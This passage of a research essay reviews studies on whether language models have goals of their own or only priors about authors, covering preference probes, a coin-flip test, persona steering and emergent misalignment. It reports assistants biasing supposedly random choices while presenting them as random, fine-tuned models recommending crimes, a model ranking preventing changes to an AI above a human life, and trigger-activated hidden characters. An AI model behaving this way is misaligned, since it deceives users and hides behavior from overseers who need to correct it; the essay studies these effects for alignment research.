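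The same author takes more seriously the possibility that a goal might coincide with good prediction on almost every input but conflict with it on a few rare ones. The agent would need no deception or extra machinery, and training would never have had an occasion to correct the goal. The author still thinks this unlikely, since a goal that extends no further than the next token is simpler to learn than one about the world. Near-empty prompts are a poor place to look for the rare inputs because they give so little information about what is at stake.

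### What internal evidence could add

Using the definition of an own goal, researchers could look inside the network for a component that ranks outcomes the same way whoever the author is, then remove it and measure the loss on ordinary text. Predictions should get worse if the component stores a correct prior, and better if it stores a preference that reduces accuracy. The result would be harder to interpret if the component also improved predictions in other ways, and removing a dormant goal would not change the loss.

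The closest existing work is on post-trained models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They turned the choices into a score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of each task prompt. The models had no persona instructions at this stage, so the scores measured the default Assistant's preferences.

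Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma other personas, including an evil one whose scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, it should have predicted the evil persona's choices about that poorly, but its readings had a correlation of +0.24 with them. Steering had a much larger effect. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, the probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% at the strongest negative setting to about 95% at the strongest positive one.

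The direction seems to encode how much the current persona favors a task, whatever that persona's tastes are, which is roughly what a goal slot would look like. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's scores, so the direction leaves most of that persona's preferences unexplained.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas, as you might expect if a single agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of one. One result resembles a shared aversion to harm, but the wording of the conversations may be enough to explain it. The probe rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant and only 1.15 points above them under the evil persona, so the average of the two favours harmless tasks. They also trained a similar probe on a separate text encoder, which plays no personas. It rated harmful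 tasks 3.23 points below harmless ones in the Assistant's conversations and 1.01 points below them in the evil persona's, so its average favours harmless tasks too.

The result may not hold for larger models or for personas that come from training. Steering along the direction didn't produce a similar effect in Qwen. When the researchers compared Qwen's default Assistant with a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, a probe trained on either one was essentially useless on the other. They suggest that a smaller model may compress its personas into a shared space, which a larger model doesn't need to do.

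A probe trained on a persona's choices between tasks would also miss any goal that never affected those choices. To look for such a goal in a base model, researchers would have to vary the outcomes described in a text while keeping its author fixed, train a probe on that difference, and check whether the probe ranks those outcomes the same way for authors with opposite aims.

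## Experiments that compare defaults across contexts

A default that only reflects which authors are common should change when the context points to someone else, while a preference of the network's own should persist. Researchers have tested whether defaults persist by changing the speaker, the kind of document or the training. Almost all the models they used were post-trained. The only base models were those in a coin-flip test and a set of small models that one team pre-trained for its own experiment.

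### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks for the Assistant. In their example, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word. A network that only predicts should give heads and tails about the same probability.

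On one prompt, post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers paired each of five tasks that the model had preferred in an earlier evaluation with each of five that it had avoided. They used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 prompts. Because of the swap, a bias toward the word "heads" could explain a single result but not the whole experiment. For each prompt, they rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1. The post-trained model gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome assigned to the preferred task, while the base model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built on usually stayed near 50%.

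In the quoted example, the probabilities rescale to 98.9% for heads and 1.1% for tails. With base-2 logarithms, the model's loss is 0.02 bits when the coin lands heads and 6.5 bits when it lands tails, which averages about 3.25 bits if the coin is fair. A model that gave each side 50% would lose 1 bit on every flip, so the lean toward heads adds about 2.25 bits per flip, or 1.56 in the natural-log units used earlier. The quoted 1% is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the added loss could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.7 bits.

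This preference multiplies the odds of heads by 88, according to the formula for an own goal in the previous section. Pre-training would penalise such a large error whenever it occurred, but post-training usually would not, because developers compute the loss only on the Assistant's words. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that this leaves the model with no direct training signal about what users are likely to write.

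Marks and colleagues offer three explanations, which correspond to the views on agency in the previous section:

- The network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's.
- The network has learned to predict situations that generally turn out the way the Assistant would like, much as a novelist might arrange a plot.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, or into all its personas, although the Assistant is still the only one with goals.

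They count the result against the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors, but don't think it helps much in deciding which of the three is right.

A simpler possibility is that post-training taught the model to avoid words that lead to harmful content, whoever is speaking, which would be closer to a filter than to a preference. The follow-up study also paired harmless tasks with harmful ones, but it found that the strength of the preference matters. Its researchers trained a probe to read the Assistant's preference between two tasks during the Assistant's own turn. In all six sets of results from instruction-tuned models, the probe's readings helped predict which pairs would bias the user's coin most. A filter that treated all harmful tasks alike would not produce that pattern, though one that responded to how harmful a task is might.

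The coin-flip result is a positive control because it shows that the test can detect a preference that crosses speakers. Such a preference affects words that belong to someone else, follows the consequences when heads and tails are swapped, and makes the predictions worse. The base model's 50% therefore can't be explained by the test being too insensitive to detect one.

The base model's 50% score is still weak evidence that it had no goal at all. Marks and colleagues chose the tasks based on the post-trained Assistant's preferences. A base model with the goal of getting more people to use Python might have no preference between a dice problem and a poisoning program, and it would then score 50% too. The result mainly shows that this base model didn't already have the Assistant's preferences.

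Who controls the outcome also matters. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked post-trained assistants to choose between activities at random, and they steered the choice towards activities they preferred while presenting it as random. The bias was strongest when they had no tools. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.53 when they could look up the computer's clock, and 0.14 when they could call a function that flips a fair coin. With the clock, the model often decided how to turn the time into a choice only after seeing the time. The Assistant was making the choice here, so its own preferences are enough to explain the bias. They could explain a similar bias in a coin flip reported by a user only if they also affect how the network predicts other people.

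### Letting the model write as the user

A less controlled way to look for carry-over is to have a chat model write the user's messages. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) calls this user-turn generation and uses it to test whether those messages react to the preceding answer. The method can also show which user a model assumes. In one sample, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct filled an empty user turn with a request for a Python program that generates secure passwords.

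In 2026, a researcher tested Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, both post-trained, by writing the start of a user's message and letting the model finish it. Qwen could play a user fairly well. When the message began with a question in broken English about installing Python software, Qwen continued in broken English that seemed slightly tidier. When the message began with a plan to build a bomb, Qwen continued it much more readily than it would have in the Assistant's turn, but the user it wrote soon claimed to be "just curious" about the theory.

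The user messages that Qwen wrote also often started to sound like its reasoning, which is full of "Okay" and "Hmm". Qwen normally writes its reasoning in a separate block before it answers, but the user messages had this style outside any such block.

Gemma mostly failed to write as a user. After "I have a problem. I", it repeated the word "own" until it was stopped. After "I have a problem.", it replied as the Assistant and offered to help.

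These tests can show that the Assistant's habits sometimes appear in someone else's turn, but not how often, because the researcher picked a few examples and didn't count how many responses showed the habits. The researcher also didn't test either model's base version, so some of the behavior may have been there before post-training. For example, people who ask about bombs online presumably often say they are only curious, and a base model would have learned that too.

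The two models also seem to have different problems. In Qwen, traits of the Assistant spread to another speaker, while Gemma seems to have lost much of its ability to write as a user. The second problem could make a default look extremely stable only because the model has no working alternative. Neither behavior is clearly aimed at an outcome. Saying "Hmm" in the wrong place makes predictions worse and has no other apparent effect. The softened bomb message is the closest thing to evidence of a preference, but a filter would also explain it.

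A model can also keep using its default character as a point of comparison while it plays another. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked the post-trained model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to summarise news articles as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then played each character again, as well as the ordinary Assistant, and judged whether it had written each summary. It claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 97% when playing the pirate, but claimed the pirate's with a probability of 30% when playing the dragon.

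For characters very unlike the Assistant, similarity to the real writer didn't predict these claims as well as how much less uncertain the model was about the text when playing the character than when playing the Assistant. G. also tried the other characters as the reference point instead of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but one of the worst for characters who resembled it.

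G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses about the author, the current character and the Assistant, with the Assistant as the standard alternative. If so, the default persists when the speaker changes, as a prior would, and the model assumes the Assistant when the evidence for the current character is poor. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from one model, but it is a useful example of a default that persists across contexts without favoring any outcome.

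### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models develop coherent, stable values of their own. They had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favors it. The larger models' choices were more consistent, and the utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or put unrelated text in front. The researchers also concluded that models have stable exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

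Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the kind of document the model was writing. They tested five post-trained models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

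In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared the contexts in pairs for each model and trait, and 37% of the 300 comparisons showed a significant difference. They also tested smaller changes on the larger Llama model. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

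A second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average across the five models, 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It didn't do this for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when no task was stated.

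The exchange rates changed more than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of context, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. Ratios also become unstable when one utility is close to zero. When the researchers averaged over pairs of contexts instead, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

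These results are evidence against the model having a single fixed set of values, at least at the level of detail that an exchange rate requires. They fit the idea that a model assumes a different author for each kind of document, since people on Reddit and people who write school essays have different opinions. But the instructions also changed the audience and tone. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants.

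Preferences that stay the same across contexts are just as ambiguous. Nearly everyone ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. A model that only imitates authors would reproduce this ranking in every context, and the result would look like a value of the network's own. To detect a goal of the network's own this way, researchers would need an outcome that plausible authors rank differently but the model ranks the same in every context.

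With no stated task, all five models leaned more towards richer countries than they did on average, and they reasoned in a formal style, like that of a school essay. When writing a video script, they leaned more towards poorer countries than average. An apparently neutral question therefore seems to bring out a particular kind of author rather than an average of the other contexts, just as a near-empty prompt does.

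### Training the model to assume someone else

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can unexpectedly change the author a model assumes. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The bird names had nothing to do with the number of states, but both the names and the number fit an author living in the nineteenth century.

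Betley and colleagues fine-tuned post-trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers simple coding requests with insecure code. The models then recommended crimes and praised dictators in conversations unrelated to programming. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

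Bayes' rule explains why such narrow training might have broad effects. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a decent one to slip a vulnerability into someone's code. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, so after four examples the Assistant is about equally likely to be malicious or decent. If the user asked for the vulnerability, a decent assistant would supply it too, so the example provides almost no evidence of malice.

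If fine-tuning literally amounted to conditioning on evidence, 6,000 examples should put all the probability on one hypothesis, but the model gave misaligned answers only 6% to 20% of the time. Some of the probability could remain on other hypotheses, such as an assistant who is merely careless. Marks and colleagues consider the conditioning view somewhat too strong.

Training can change a model's goals as well as its guess about the author, so a default that shifts under training was not necessarily a prior. In the coin-flip test, the base model had no bias and the post-trained version had a large one, so training had added something very much like a preference that holds across speakers. A model that starts recommending crimes after training on insecure code could have revised its guess about the author or acquired a new goal.

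A default that does not move under fine-tuning would be much more informative than one that does. As a rough illustration, suppose a researcher considers a prior and a goal equally likely, and expects fine-tuning to move the default 95% of the time if it is a prior and 80% if it is a goal. If the default moves, the probability that it is a prior rises only from 50% to 54%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 20%.

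#### A direction that existed before the fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigates what changes inside the network. On one account, the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. On the other, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of what it strengthens happens to affect other behavior. The first account requires the model to represent the relevant kind of author before fine-tuning.

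Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four domains, including computer code.

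Fine-tuning on bad advice made the model broadly misaligned in 27.7% of its answers. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, but removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the directions made the broader misalignment disappear, which suggests that the model already represented a reckless speaker and that fine-tuning made that speaker the default. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad adviser, which would also explain why the broader misalignment disappeared.

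The rest of the evidence for the first account is weaker. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but ordinary chat text pushed it further than the insecure code did. After full training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, at least as often as the others (1.8% to 5.2%). So the contrast that Betley and colleagues found didn't appear in this model.

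Nadaf also leaves open whether the directions come from pre-training or post-training, because the starting model had been through both. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that a feature controlling this kind of misalignment in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This is consistent with the directions coming from pre-training, though GPT-4o is a different model and was also post-trained.

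In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either on incorrect advice or on answers written by an evil character. The evil answers made both models much more misaligned, while the incorrect advice had almost no effect. The latter result seems to contradict Nadaf's 27.7% for the same Qwen model, but the training data differed, and Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to cause harm or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

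They also trained models to show the character only when a trigger, such as a rare word, came before the user's message. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally. A researcher who sampled only ordinary prompts would find only the usual default.

#### Adding an author from the start of pre-training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant training experiment for base models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text. For some models, they inserted a short comment into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, a fictional assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read. The comments follow a written constitution of values and make up only about 0.55% of the text. A special marker precedes each comment, and the researchers later used the same marker to introduce the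 Assistant's replies in chats.

All the models then had the same post-training, on answers written in the same assistant's voice. Before and after post-training, the researchers gave the models moral dilemmas, in which some options involve deception or other risky behavior, and questions about which action fits the constitution. The table compares the model that had comments throughout pre-training with an ordinary model.

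| Test | Advantage before post-training | Advantage after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |
| Following the constitution | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Hardest constitution questions | All models near chance | About 18 points |

By these measures, the comments hardly changed the defaults of the base models (left). The 2.8-point advantage on the constitution questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The small advantage on the dilemmas is more believable because it persisted throughout pre-training and averaged 3.9 points.

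Yet the comments did affect what the model learned in post-training. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on the comments still cited the missing articles, on average at 21% of its usual rate. Its advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were in the same voice as the comments.

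The growth from 2.8 to 18.2 points may depend partly on the prompt format. The researchers gave the base models plain text and the post-trained models chat-formatted prompts, so a model's scores before and after post-training aren't comparable. The result also may not hold at other scales. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas after post-training was only 2.2 points.

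The obvious reading is that the fictional assistant became one of many authors the base model could imitate, too rare to affect its default much, and that post-training then selected it. This fits the author-prior explanation well, but it doesn't rule out a change of goal, because post-training could also have built a preference from what the comments had taught. The plain-text prompts also lacked the marker that came before every comment in pre-training. If the base model had given much safer answers with the marker, the author would already have been available, and post-training would mainly have had to make it the default.
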